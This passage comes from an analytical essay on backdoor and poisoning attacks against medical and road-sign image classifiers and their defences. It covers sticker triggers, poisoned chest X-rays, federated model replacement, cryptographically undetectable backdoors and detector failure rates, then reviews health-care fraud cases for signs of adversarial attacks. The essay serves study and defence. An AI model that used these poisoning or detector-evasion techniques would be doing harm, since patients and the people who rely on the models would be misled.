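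A new scan, on another machine and with different staff, could expose all four kinds of tampering because it doesn't depend on the first file. It would even catch a technician who scanned the wrong person. Rescanning costs money and, for CT, exposes the patient to more radiation, so an insurer could limit it to a small random sample of claims. If the insurer rechecks a share r of claims and a clinic files n false ones, the chance of rechecking at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 2% and n = 100, that is 87%. A mole that the dermatologist has already cut out can't be imaged again, but the insurer can ask for the tissue.

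## Insiders who can change the training data or the model

An insider who can change the training data or the model before deployment only has to act once, rather than editing scans for every false claim as a clinic would have to.

These insiders differ in how much they control. A data labeller can give images wrong labels and perhaps add extra images, but someone else runs the training. A hospital in a federated scheme controls its own images and the weight changes it sends to the shared model. A supplier of pretrained weights controls everything until a customer downloads the file. An engineer who ships updates can replace the finished model or change the ordinary software around it. The health-records company Practice Fusion took a drug maker's money to shape the alerts its software showed to doctors, which required no machine learning.

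### The objective behind a backdoor

The attacker wants a classifier that is as accurate as an honest one on ordinary images, because the customer would otherwise reject it. The attacker also wants it to return a chosen label c* whenever the trigger is present. Let T(x) be the image x with the trigger added. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, write the training objective as a sum over two groups of images:

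Σ over clean images of L(x, c; θ) + Σ over poisoned images of L(T(x), c*; θ)

A developer who trains on a poisoned training set unknowingly minimises this sum. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the total number of images in the set.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) distinguishes dirty-label poisoning, where the attacker also changes the label, from clean-label poisoning, where the label stays correct. A stop sign with a yellow sticky note and the label "speed limit" is a dirty-label example, and anyone who looks at it will see the mistake. A clean-label attacker could put notes only on real speed-limit signs, so that a reviewer finds nothing wrong. Clean-label attacks tend to be weaker because the model can learn to predict the label from the sign itself, so it gives the note less weight.

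### Why a clean test set can't reveal it

Suppose one internal value t in a sign classifier is 1 when the sign has a yellow note on it and 0 otherwise. The classifier outputs "stop" when the score s + v·t is positive, where s sums up the rest of the picture and v is a weight. A typical stop sign has s = 4. Training on clean data leaves v at about zero, but poisoned images lower it to, say, −10. A stop sign with a note then scores 4 − 10 = −6, so the classifier does not output "stop".

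If the test set contains no notes, t is 0 for every image and v has no effect. The clean and backdoored models then give the same output for every test image, however many the tester uses.

Suppose one stop sign in 10,000 has a yellow note in the right place. A test set with 2,000 stop signs would have an 18% chance of including at least one. Even then, the tester would see one error on top of the 200 or so that a 90% accurate model makes anyway.

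### Sticky notes on stop signs

Real networks don't separate the trigger from everything else so neatly, so a backdoor can somewhat reduce accuracy on images without the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) measured this on a detector that sorts American signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added pictures of signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits. The sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and was about the size of a Post-it note.

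| Trigger | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed limits | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points, even though the averages look harmless. A customer who checked each type of sign might have noticed the drop, but only with an unpoisoned model for comparison. Gu and colleagues don't report what share of the sign training data they poisoned. In their tests on handwritten digits, poisoning 10% was enough for the attack to work.

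They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but the network had to locate the sign in the scene as well as classify it, which the first sticker attacks by Eykholt's group didn't require.

Customers often retrain a downloaded network for their own task, so Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. They took a backdoored network trained on American signs, kept its early layers, and retrained the last three on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from an American one without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's was 70.2%.

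The backdoor had therefore survived in a weaker form, causing extra errors instead of one chosen label. The sticky-note example suggests that this happens because retraining replaces v but keeps the layers that compute t. Clean Swedish signs have t = 0, so training never adjusts the new v. It stays near its random starting value and pushes the answer in an arbitrary direction whenever a note appears. A supplier can make this push stronger before the retraining. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the neurons that responded only to the trigger by 20, accuracy after retraining dropped to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean signs.

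### How this differs from having the weights

A backdoor attacker chooses a pattern and makes the network sensitive to it, whereas a white-box attacker has to search for a pattern to which the finished network is already sensitive. Nobody has to compute gradients during a backdoor attack, so an accomplice only needs to know what to place and where. The trigger can be an ordinary object that looks less suspicious than a computed sticker.

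Some earlier defences also don't stop backdoor attacks. Adversarial training doesn't cover changes as large as a sticky note, and a signature on the scan doesn't help if a technician places the trigger in front of the scanner.

A backdoor attacker needs access both before the model goes into service and while it is in use, whereas someone with stolen weights needs access only then. A common object can set off the backdoor by accident, which might expose it.

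### Poisoned chest X-rays

In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 diseases. They added a 3-by-3-pixel black square to 40% of the training images and labeled those images as showing a chosen disease. When the square appeared on X-rays without that disease, the trained model reported the disease with at least 60% confidence in 99.9% of cases.

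This is less impressive given that the clean control already reached 57%. At a 90% confidence threshold the gap was much wider, at 99.8% against 27% for the control. The AUROC on clean images was 0.85 with or without the backdoor. These are the best results from any point in training. At the worst point, success at the 90% threshold was only 67%, and an attacker who only supplies data can't choose when training stops.

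Few insiders could alter 40% of a training set unnoticed, but an attack can work with far less. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) added a white 3-by-3-pixel square to 47 of 4,708 training chest X-rays (1%) and labelled them "normal". The square then made the model miss pneumonia in 98.9% of cases, and accuracy on clean images didn't fall. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so the square took up about a tenth of the width and was probably easier to learn than the same square on a full-size X-ray.

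Khan and colleagues needed even fewer images to attack medical models that match images with short texts, but their attacker runs the training. A hospital can adapt such a model without changing its weights by learning a prompt, a short list of numbers that replaces the wording around each label. Prompts are small files that people share online, so a malicious supplier can offer one with a backdoor.

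The team used 32 training images per label and poisoned 5% of them, which would be about three images in a task with two labels. The trigger combined faint noise of up to 8/255 with a small patch. It worked at least 99.1% of the time for two models, MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, on three collections of chest X-rays. Prompts made for MedCLIP were nearly as effective on BioMedCLIP as prompts made for BioMedCLIP itself, but prompts made for BioMedCLIP lost much of their effect on MedCLIP.

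### What the healthcare analysis measured

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026; preprint 2025), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, whatever the size of the training set. They expect that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months.

The paper reports no original experiments. Its sample numbers come from a review of 41 studies, and its detection times are based on expert judgement. Its eight attack scenarios are hypothetical, and its confidence rating for each is medium or low. In one scenario, an insider adds about 250 poisoned X-rays to a million others so that a model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients.

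The numbers the paper takes from other studies are also weaker evidence about medical images than they appear. For radiology and pathology networks, the paper gives success rates of 70 to 95% and cites a later version of *BadNets*, a study of digits and road signs. For its figures on vision transformers, a network design from 2020, it cites a paper from 2018. The claim that the number of poisoned samples matters, rather than their share of the training data, is based on a study of language models.

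That claim could still be right. In the sticky-note example, clean images have t = 0, so training on them never moves v back towards zero. Adding a million more wouldn't undo the effect of 250 poisoned ones. Researchers could test this on X-rays by keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones.

The paper is more convincing about who has access. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators add to training data as part of their jobs. They keep that access when a hospital builds its own model, and the hospital usually still starts from a network that someone else pretrained.

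### Hospitals that train a model together

In federated learning, each hospital trains the current shared model on its own images and sends the resulting weight changes to a server, which averages them. Suppose that nine of ten hospitals want to raise some weight by 0.1, and the tenth wants the shared weight to fall by 1. The tenth hospital sends −10.9, and the average is

(9 × 0.1 − 10.9) / 10 = −1

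*CARVY-FL* (2026) calls this model replacement and treats it as the main threat when combined with a backdoor, because the shared model still performs normally on clean data. The malicious participant can be fake, or an honest participant that someone has hacked. In medicine, hacking is the more likely route because a fake hospital is hard to set up.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, call security research on healthcare AI highly unbalanced in the settings and attackers it covers. The success rates here for federated backdoors, for example, don't come from hospital data. In *Let's Focus* (2024), a single malicious participant among 100 kept a success rate above 60% on every dataset, within five points of the result with ten participants. All participants started from the same pretrained network and left its feature-extracting layers frozen, so honest participants couldn't retrain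 them. Hospitals that jointly retrain only the last layers of a public network would be in much the same position.

If every layer of the model keeps changing, updates from honest participants gradually weaken a backdoor. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a trigger from combined patterns to slow this down. On German road signs, its success rate 120 rounds after the attack was over 50% higher than the baseline attack's.

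Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that limits how far one participant can shift the result. The median of the ten changes above is +0.1, whatever the tenth hospital sends. If the server instead caps the size of every change at 0.2, the average is +0.07. An attacker can respond by keeping each change within the normal range and shifting the model slightly in every round. Robust aggregation can also exclude useful changes from honest hospitals. A children's hospital might send unusual changes because its patients are different, and a median could discard the changes that would most improve the model's performance on children.

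Voting, the approach behind *CARVY-FL*, limits the influence of a malicious participant. If ten hospitals split into pairs and each pair trains its own model, one malicious hospital controls only one of the five votes and can't overturn a label on which the other four models agree. However, each model is trained on data from far fewer patients, so it will probably be less accurate.

### Recording sources and signing models

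Provenance records show who supplied and labelled each image, so a developer who finds one poisoned image can remove everything from the same source and retrain. The records don't show which images are poisoned. Abtahi and colleagues note that institutional archives often lack such records.

A second labeller can also check a random sample. With Tamang's 47 poisoned images among 4,708, a sample of 300 would include at least one poisoned image about 95% of the time. If 250 in a million were poisoned, the same sample would include one 7% of the time. A clean-label attack passes this check because its labels are correct.

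A supplier can digitally sign a model file so that users can detect a tampered copy on a download site, and so that an intruder on an update server can't substitute another model without the signing key. The signature doesn't show how the supplier trained the model, so an engineer with the right to sign releases can still sign a backdoored one. The supplier can prevent this by requiring a second person to rebuild the model from the recorded data, code and random numbers and get the same file, but it then has to pay for the training twice.

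### Removing outliers from the training data

Someone who has the training set can look for images that differ from others with the same label. Tamang tested two standard methods that use the network's internal features. Activation clustering splits each label's images into two groups and flags the smaller one if it makes up no more than 35% of the total. The spectral method finds the direction in which the features vary most and scores each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.

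The table includes the everyday pictures of CIFAR-10 and is in order of how much of the target label the attacker had poisoned.

| Images | Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target label | Attack success | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
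| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28.0% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |

In the last row both methods fail, while the attack works almost perfectly. Clustering probably fails because half of the target label's images are poisoned, so neither group is small enough to flag. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method fails, but a likely reason is that its scores can't separate two groups of equal size. Suppose clean images sit at 0 and poisoned ones at 1 along the main direction, and let a be the poisoned share of the label. The average is then a, so clean images score a² and poisoned ones (1 − a)². At a = 0.28 the scores are 0.08 and 0.52, which are easy to tell apart, but at a = 0.5 both are 0.25.

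A developer can guard against this by watching for a label that suddenly has twice as many images as expected. False alarms are harder to plan for, since clustering on clean CIFAR-10 data flagged nothing in three training runs but at least 3% of all images in the other two.

Tamang's trigger was also a plain white square, not designed to evade the detectors. Khan and colleagues found that their triggered images didn't form a single cluster, so methods of this kind may miss them. A hospital that buys a finished model usually has no training data to examine.

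### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, needs only the weights and some clean images. For each label c*, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

E[ L((1 − m)·x + m·p, c*) ] + λ · (size of m)

To check a classifier for a backdoor, a defender can search, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to most images. If a German traffic-sign classifier has 43 labels, and the patch is about 150 pixels for each of 42 of them but only 9 pixels for "80" (the 80 km/h speed limit), then the "80" label may have a backdoor.

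Many medical classifiers have only two labels, so defences that compare labels have almost nothing to compare. A difference between the two may not mean tampering, since Koga and Takemoto found that medical classifiers nobody had tampered with were far easier to push towards one label than the other. Nwadike and colleagues add that these defences make assumptions about the trigger's size, that most fail when the attacker targets more than one label, and that none suited X-ray models that can report several diseases at once. They suggest using heat maps to show which areas of the image influenced the answer. In their example, the highlighted area shifted from the lungs to the trigger, which a radiologist could notice. A trigger made of faint noise across the whole image wouldn't show up so clearly.

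Published detection rates are often too optimistic because the attacks in the tests poisoned more training data than necessary. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack succeeds about 90% of the time, and reports that this makes backdoors substantially harder to detect than in the original tests. Its attacks on German road signs include one that changes a single pixel. In Tamang's tests, less poisoning helped the defender. The results probably differ because the methods Tamang tested compare training images with each other, whereas the detectors in the 2025 paper examine how the trained model responds.

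### Retraining and repair

Retraining on clean data removes some backdoors but leaves others, as in the tests on Swedish signs. Khan and colleagues propose a more targeted repair for prompts, in which the hospital trains a new prompt on a few clean images, using a loss that pushes it away from the suspect prompt. With MedCLIP and a collection of COVID-19 images, the trigger's success rate fell from 99.6% to 5.1%. With BioMedCLIP on the same images, it fell only from 100% to 54.4%, and in one test on tissue slides it was still 66.6%.

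The noise in the trigger may work even without a backdoor. The attacker computes it against the unchanged image network, so it is also an ordinary adversarial pattern, and a new prompt can't fully remove the network's weakness to such patterns. Khan and colleagues leave the study of attackers who plan for the repair to future work.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there are backdoors that no test can detect in time polynomial in the size of the model, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

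One of their constructions works on any classifier and can't be detected by testers who can only query the model. The attacker builds a check for a digital signature into the model. Hiding a valid signature in the faintest details of an image then makes the model change its answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one image on which the backdoored and original models differ. The proof assumes that unforgeable signatures exist. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it is enough to assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The proof doesn't cover a tester who has the weights and could look for the signature check.

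Other constructions defeat even testers who have the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains why this guarantee is stronger: such a tester can run every test that an outsider can, and more besides. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers, which contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of network:

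- For networks built on random Fourier features, they assume that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard. Its hardness follows from that of lattice problems, which also underlie some modern encryption.
- For networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, they assume that sparse PCA is hard, which means finding a hidden direction that involves only a few of many variables.

Classifiers for scans and road signs have many trained layers, so these white-box proofs don't apply to them directly. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) names this as a main limitation of the 2022 work, and adds that a later extension to arbitrary networks relies on a form of program obfuscation that remains impractical. Other work is narrowing this gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the cryptographic approach towards pretrained image classifiers, and *Statistically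 Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes backdoors that no test could detect, even with unlimited computing power.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who influences training only through labels, such as a data labeller, can't get cryptographic protection for the trigger. Training on the poisoned labels teaches the model the trigger from examples, so a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it too. The experiments used language models, but the proof isn't specific to them. A hospital that has never seen the trigger has no examples of it, so the result is most useful after an incident, when investigators have some triggered images and want to find the rest. To plant an undetectable backdoor, an attacker needs control of the weights or the random numbers, which a supplier or a release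 engineer has.

Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that don't depend on it. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the supplier ran it correctly, but this works only if the customer already knows what training to ask for. Training the model for a few more rounds doesn't help against the signature backdoor, which the researchers designed to survive it.

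Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, can help. Its certificate holds for any classifier, including a backdoored one, so a trigger smaller than the certified radius can't change the vote. But a sticky note used as a trigger is far larger than that radius, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a stronger trigger.

Abtahi and colleagues propose running models from different vendors side by side and investigating systematic disagreements. A trigger planted in one model should not affect the other, so this method doesn't require anyone to find the backdoor in advance. Nobody has yet validated it in hospitals. The vendors would also have to be truly independent, since two products built on the same poisoned pretrained network could make the same mistake.

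## The case for expecting adversarial fraud in medicine, and the fraud on record

The attacks on medical images described so far took place in research, where nobody was trying to get paid. The best-known argument that fraudsters will follow comes from Finlayson's team. Finlayson and colleagues made it in 2018, alongside their experiments on three medical classifiers, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues put it to a wider readership in *Science* in March 2019. It comes down to four premises:

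1. Payment for treatment, or approval of a drug, will depend on a classifier's output.
2. People who gain from that output control the image that goes in.
3. A small change to the image can flip the output.
4. Simpler tampering, such as sending in another patient's image, is easier to catch.

The *Science* article describes a scenario in which an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier confirms the diagnosis. Dishonest clinics then submit pictures of other patients' moles. When the insurer starts checking that each picture shows the right patient, the clinics switch to adding adversarial noise.

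Health care fraud involves enough money to motivate adversarial attacks. The 2018 paper puts US health spending at $3.3 trillion in 2016 and cites an estimate that fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Estimates of undetected crime are rough, but even a small fraction of that amount would be enough.

The argument is weak at premise 4, which compares noise only with other ways of tampering with an image. A clinic can also cheat without altering an image, for example by billing for work it never did. The argument holds only if those methods also become harder or riskier.

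### Does payment depend on a classifier?

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues called it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses, since insurers already demanded particular tests as proof. A year later, the *Science* article reported that many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text to support claims.

The startup Pearl sells dental insurers software that reviews the images attached to claims, according to Becker's Dental's *How AI is being used to stop dental insurance fraud*, which summarizes a report in The Wall Street Journal. The software first compares each image with others to find duplicates and near duplicates, which would expose a dentist who uses one X-ray to bill for several patients. It then checks whether the image matches the procedure on the claim. Pearl built the software using tens of millions of dental images.

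Pearl, which sells the software, says it has found thousands of cases of dentists reusing images, but the rate can't be calculated without the number of claims checked. Five thousand repeats among 50 million images, for example, would be one in 10,000. Some repeats are also innocent, such as when a dentist resubmits a refused claim or when one X-ray shows two bad teeth. Liberty Dental Plan, an insurer that works with Pearl, says that 17 to 20% of its claims each year are fraudulent. The article doesn't explain how Liberty identifies fraud, so the figure could include treatment that a reviewer merely thought unnecessary.

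A classifier influences some dental payments, but it is also unclear how much the software decides. Pearl's chief executive says it is meant to give insurers information to act on, which suggests that people still make the decision.

The search for duplicates also matters for premise 4. If Pearl's count is even roughly right, some dentists have taken the first step in the *Science* sequence and some insurers have taken the second, so dental insurance is a good place to watch for the third. But the search is done by a program that compares images, and a dentist might be able to alter a reused X-ray so that the program no longer matches it. Finlayson's team didn't consider attacks on the matching.

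In most of medicine, the automated checks that already affect payment use billing codes, and providers have long adjusted the codes they submit. The *Science* article gives an example from the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists. The site advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination, and to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Changing the codes this way requires no computation, but it closely resembles an adversarial example because the patient is the same and every code is true, yet the insurer's decision probably changes.

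### Small changes that hardly look like tampering

The experiments on white-box, transfer and query attacks provide strong laboratory evidence for premise 3. No one has published a comparable test of a classifier that an insurer uses to approve claims, so we don't know how easily an attacker could change such a classifier's output.

The *Science* article also cites work in which rotating an image to a particular angle was enough to fool a modern network, and points out that a dermatologist could hold the camera at any angle. Adding computed noise to a photograph is plainly fraud, but an investigator would struggle to prove that a doctor chose an angle dishonestly. Rotation may be less of a threat to medical classifiers than this suggests, because Finlayson's own skin and eye classifiers were trained on images rotated through every angle, which should make them less sensitive to it.

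The article also describes a hypothetical insurer that refuses opioid prescriptions when software rates the patient's risk of abuse as high. Replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" in the notes lowers the rating. A doctor might make these changes because a patient in severe pain needs the drug. Premise 2 therefore covers people other than fraudsters, including some who would feel they were doing the right thing.

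### The dentist who broke teeth

Scott Charmoli, a dentist in Wisconsin, controlled everything about the images he sent to insurers. Beginning in 2015, he persuaded patients that they needed crowns, broke their teeth with his drill, and took photographs and X-rays of the damage. According to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (2022), insurers assumed that the images showed the teeth before treatment, and paid. When an insurer initially denied a claim, he made false statements to support it. He billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019.

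A jury convicted the Grafton dentist in March 2022. In July a judge sentenced him to 54 months in prison, and he had to forfeit just over $1 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Grafton Dentist Sentenced to 54 months’ imprisonment* (2022).

In threat-model terms, Charmoli controlled the physical scene. He deceived the insurers, and neither announcement mentions a classifier. Image software would probably not have stopped him. Each picture was new, showed the right patient and was unaltered, so it would have passed a duplicate search, an identity check and a digital-signature check. A classifier that compared the image with the claim would have correctly found a broken tooth.

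This is the best evidence against premise 4. Charmoli's method was crude, and he used it for years. It also had an advantage over adversarial noise, because a broken tooth misleads a human reviewer as well as a classifier.

The number of crowns was harder to hide. Charmoli did more than 700 a year from 2015 to 2019, and more than 1,000 in each of the first two years. In one insurer's data, he ranked in or above the 95th percentile of Wisconsin dentists every year from 2016 to 2019. One dentist in twenty ranks that high by definition, so the ranking only justifies a closer look, such as comparing the damage with an earlier X-ray of the same tooth. A clinic that used adversarial noise to get as many claims paid would stand out in the same way.

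### The vendor that sold its prompts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made electronic health-record software that showed doctors alerts during a patient's visit, such as a reminder to assess pain. The company asked a major opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. In 2020 Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million, about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and the rest in civil settlements.

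The civil settlement covered 13 other arrangements with drug companies. The government alleged that sponsors could choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when a doctor would see it and sometimes write its text. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing such alerts between 2014 and 2019.

The opioid maker paid to use Practice Fusion's insider access. The alerts misled doctors, but there was no classifier to deceive, and the software worked as its makers intended. The case supports the idea that companies will pay to influence medical software, but it also shows a way around premise 2, since a company that can pay a vendor to change the software's output doesn't need to control its input. With diagnostic software, the equivalent might be paying a vendor to lower the score at which the product recommends treatment. That would take a tiny edit to ordinary code and would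 reach every customer at once.

The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had misled the body that certified its software by saying that users could export a standard set of patient summaries, which several versions couldn't do. After certification, the company allegedly disabled the feature altogether. A regulator who tests a classifier before release could be misled in the same way if the vendor can change the product afterwards.

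### What the 2026 charges describe

In June 2026 the US government announced charges against 455 people, including 90 doctors and other licensed professionals, over more than $6.5 billion in alleged false claims. The Department of Justice's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026) credits data analytics with helping to pick the targets. In most cases, the department's *Case Summaries* (2026) allege services that nobody provided or patients didn't need, kickbacks, or false records. In others, they allege stolen identities, forged signatures or diverted drugs.

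The table gives five of the schemes, with the amounts that prosecutors allege.

| Alleged scheme | Billed | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling sessions that never took place, with fake records | $92 million | $75 million | 81% |
| COVID-19 test kits that patients never requested or received | $342 million | $240 million | 70% |
| Unnecessary skin grafts for wounds, sold through kickbacks | $1.2 billion | $614 million | 51% |
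| Heart tests on student athletes, with false diagnoses | $89 million | $13 million | 15% |
| Medical equipment and dressings that two companies never supplied | $3.76 billion | $5.7 million | 0.2% |

Defendants billed the $6.5 billion but received far less. The equipment scheme probably makes up more than half of that total, yet only $5.7 million reached the two companies' accounts. Payers can evidently stop some very large and obvious frauds, but they still paid most of the money claimed for counselling sessions that never took place.

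The defendant in the heart-test case is a cardiologist who allegedly signed off on results within seconds of opening them. Prosecutors say he marked one student's tests as normal although some of them carried unconfirmed interpretations noting possible abnormalities. The student died of cardiac arrest about 24 days later. The cardiologist controlled what happened after the test, so putting a false diagnosis on a claim did not require altering the test.

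Only one of the summaries, on the COVID-19 test kits, mentions AI. A man in Illinois allegedly sold Medicare patients' details to laboratories, which billed for the kits. He and others also gave one or more of the laboratories fake recordings of phone calls in which patients seemed to agree to receive the kits. The supplier of the recordings had told him they were AI-generated. The scheme required patients' personal details and an audio generator but no access to a classifier, and the summary doesn't mention any software that the recordings had to fool.

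### Fraud with X-rays and with altered documents

None of the June 2026 summaries describes adversarial noise, or a scan that someone altered or generated with AI. Other prosecutions involve X-rays, but the methods were more ordinary. Thomas O'Lear, who ran a portable X-ray company in Ohio, billed for thousands of examinations that the company didn't carry out. He received 15 years in prison for a $2 million fraud, according to AuntMinnie's *President of Ohio portable x-ray firm gets 15-year prison term*. The Californian surgeon Gary Wisner took far too many real X-rays, according to Smith's *Investigators see through California doctor's X-ray scam*. O'Lear needed only access to the billing system, and Wisner used his ordinary authority to order and take images. Neither report mentions a classifier.

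The closest parallel to an adversarial attack is a fraud that used altered doctors' orders. In May 2026 a Florida jury convicted Brett Blackman, the founder of HealthSplash, whose platform generated false orders for medical equipment, the Department of Justice announced. Blackman and his partners altered the orders to get them past Medicare's audits, according to the department's *National Fraud Enforcement Division's Healthcare Fraud Unit Secures Six Trial Convictions*. They billed more than $1 billion, and Medicare paid more than $450 million. But the input was a document, the people who altered it controlled the platform that produced it, and the published accounts mention no classifier.

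Prosecutors in these cases accused nobody of adding adversarial noise to a medical image or billing for an AI-generated scan. The *Science* article likewise reported in 2019 that such attacks had yet to turn up in health care. Such cases could still exist. Nearly all the cases here come from announcements by US authorities, so they could exclude a prosecution abroad or in a local court, or a fraud that an insurer settled privately.

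Insurers expect AI to make fraud worse. Kurt Spear, who oversees provider investigations at the insurer Highmark, says in Insurance Business' *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* that the industry is now starting to see this. AI had already featured in federal charges against two executives of Pakistani marketing companies in June 2025, according to the same article.

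Warnings about fake images so far concern other kinds of insurance. The law firm Debevoise's note *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) uses a car and a water-damaged property as its examples. It recommends asking for several photographs from different angles, the original files, or a live video call in which the insurer's adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. A video call would work for a mole but not for an X-ray. The difficulty of making fake scans can't explain the lack of a medical example, since radiologists missed many X-rays generated by ChatGPT in the 2026 *Radiology* study.

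### Why the record is thin

The simplest explanation, and the one with the most evidence, is that easier methods work. A fake counselling record takes a few minutes to write and needs no image, no substitute model and no knowledge of the insurer's software. Even fraud that involves images can be simple. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary operations before a court sentenced him to 22 years in prison.

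However, all this evidence comes from people who got caught. It shows that crude fraud often pays for a while, but not that it is safe. O'Lear's 15-year sentence for a $2 million fraud might persuade a careful criminal to look for a method that is harder to detect. The prevalence of fraud therefore supports both Finlayson's team, who see it as proof of motive, and sceptics, who can see it as proof that nobody needs a better method.

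Another explanation is that few payments yet depend on an image classifier. This fits the 2026 charges well, since much of the list is equipment, skin grafts, counselling, home care and patient transport, all of which can be claimed without a scan. Both explanations fit the present, but if this one is right, adversarial noise should appear soon after insurers begin to rely on classifiers, whereas if simple methods are good enough, fraudsters will mostly find other ways round the classifier, as Charmoli could have done with his drill.

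The attacks may also be happening without anyone looking for them. Investigators in these cases relied on billing data, financial records and, in the HealthSplash case, an undercover agent who posed as a patient. None of these would reveal noise in an image file. A fraud that used noise might already be on record as another kind of fraud. If a dermatologist had used noise to make an insurer's classifier approve the removal of thousands of harmless moles, prosecutors could prove that the operations were unnecessary without asking why the software had approved them.

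Undetected attacks on payments are hard to rule out, but there can't be many if few payments depend on a classifier. Adversarial noise also doesn't hide an unusual number of procedures. Undetected attacks are most plausible in small numbers and on borderline cases.

On present evidence, the availability of easier ways to commit fraud and the small role of classifiers in medicine are together enough to explain why the fraud on record includes no adversarial attacks. Some attacks may also have gone undetected, but so far there is no positive evidence of them.

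### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Insurers could settle part of the question by publishing how many claims they approve based on a classifier's output, without a person looking at the image. If the number is close to zero, that alone would explain the fraud record.

If the number is large, an insurer could take a random sample of those claims, get each original image directly from the scanner or camera, and run its classifier on both the original and the copy the clinic submitted. Two images that look the same but get different labels would be a strong sign of adversarial noise, unless the case is borderline or the file was heavily compressed. Finding such noise would mean that nobody had been looking for it. If the sample instead turned up reused X-rays, other patients' scans and damage like Charmoli's, the better explanation would be that easier methods were available.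 Comparing the files wouldn't reveal staged damage, so the insurer would also need earlier images or a fresh examination.

The sample has to be fairly large. If a share q of claims contains noise, the chance that a random sample of n claims contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. An insurer that checked 3,000 claims and found nothing could be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.1%. Ten million claims could still include almost 10,000 altered images, so it would make sense to check additional claims from clinics with unusually high volumes.

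An insurer without the original images could look for signs of fraud in its classifier's scores. Adversarial noise can push scores unusually high, as it did with Finlayson's models, and a more careful attacker might stop just above the score needed for payment. Either would change the pattern of a clinic's scores, starting in the month payment began to depend on them. That change wouldn't prove fraud, because an honest clinic might respond to the new rule by taking sharper photographs or submitting only clear cases.

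Dental insurers could track, without much extra work, how fraud changes after dentists learn about the search for duplicate X-rays. If duplicates fall and false claims shift towards staged damage or procedures that need no image, simple methods of fraud still work well enough. Copies altered to escape the matching software would be the first real evidence for the sequence in the *Science* article.

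### Whether to wait for a case

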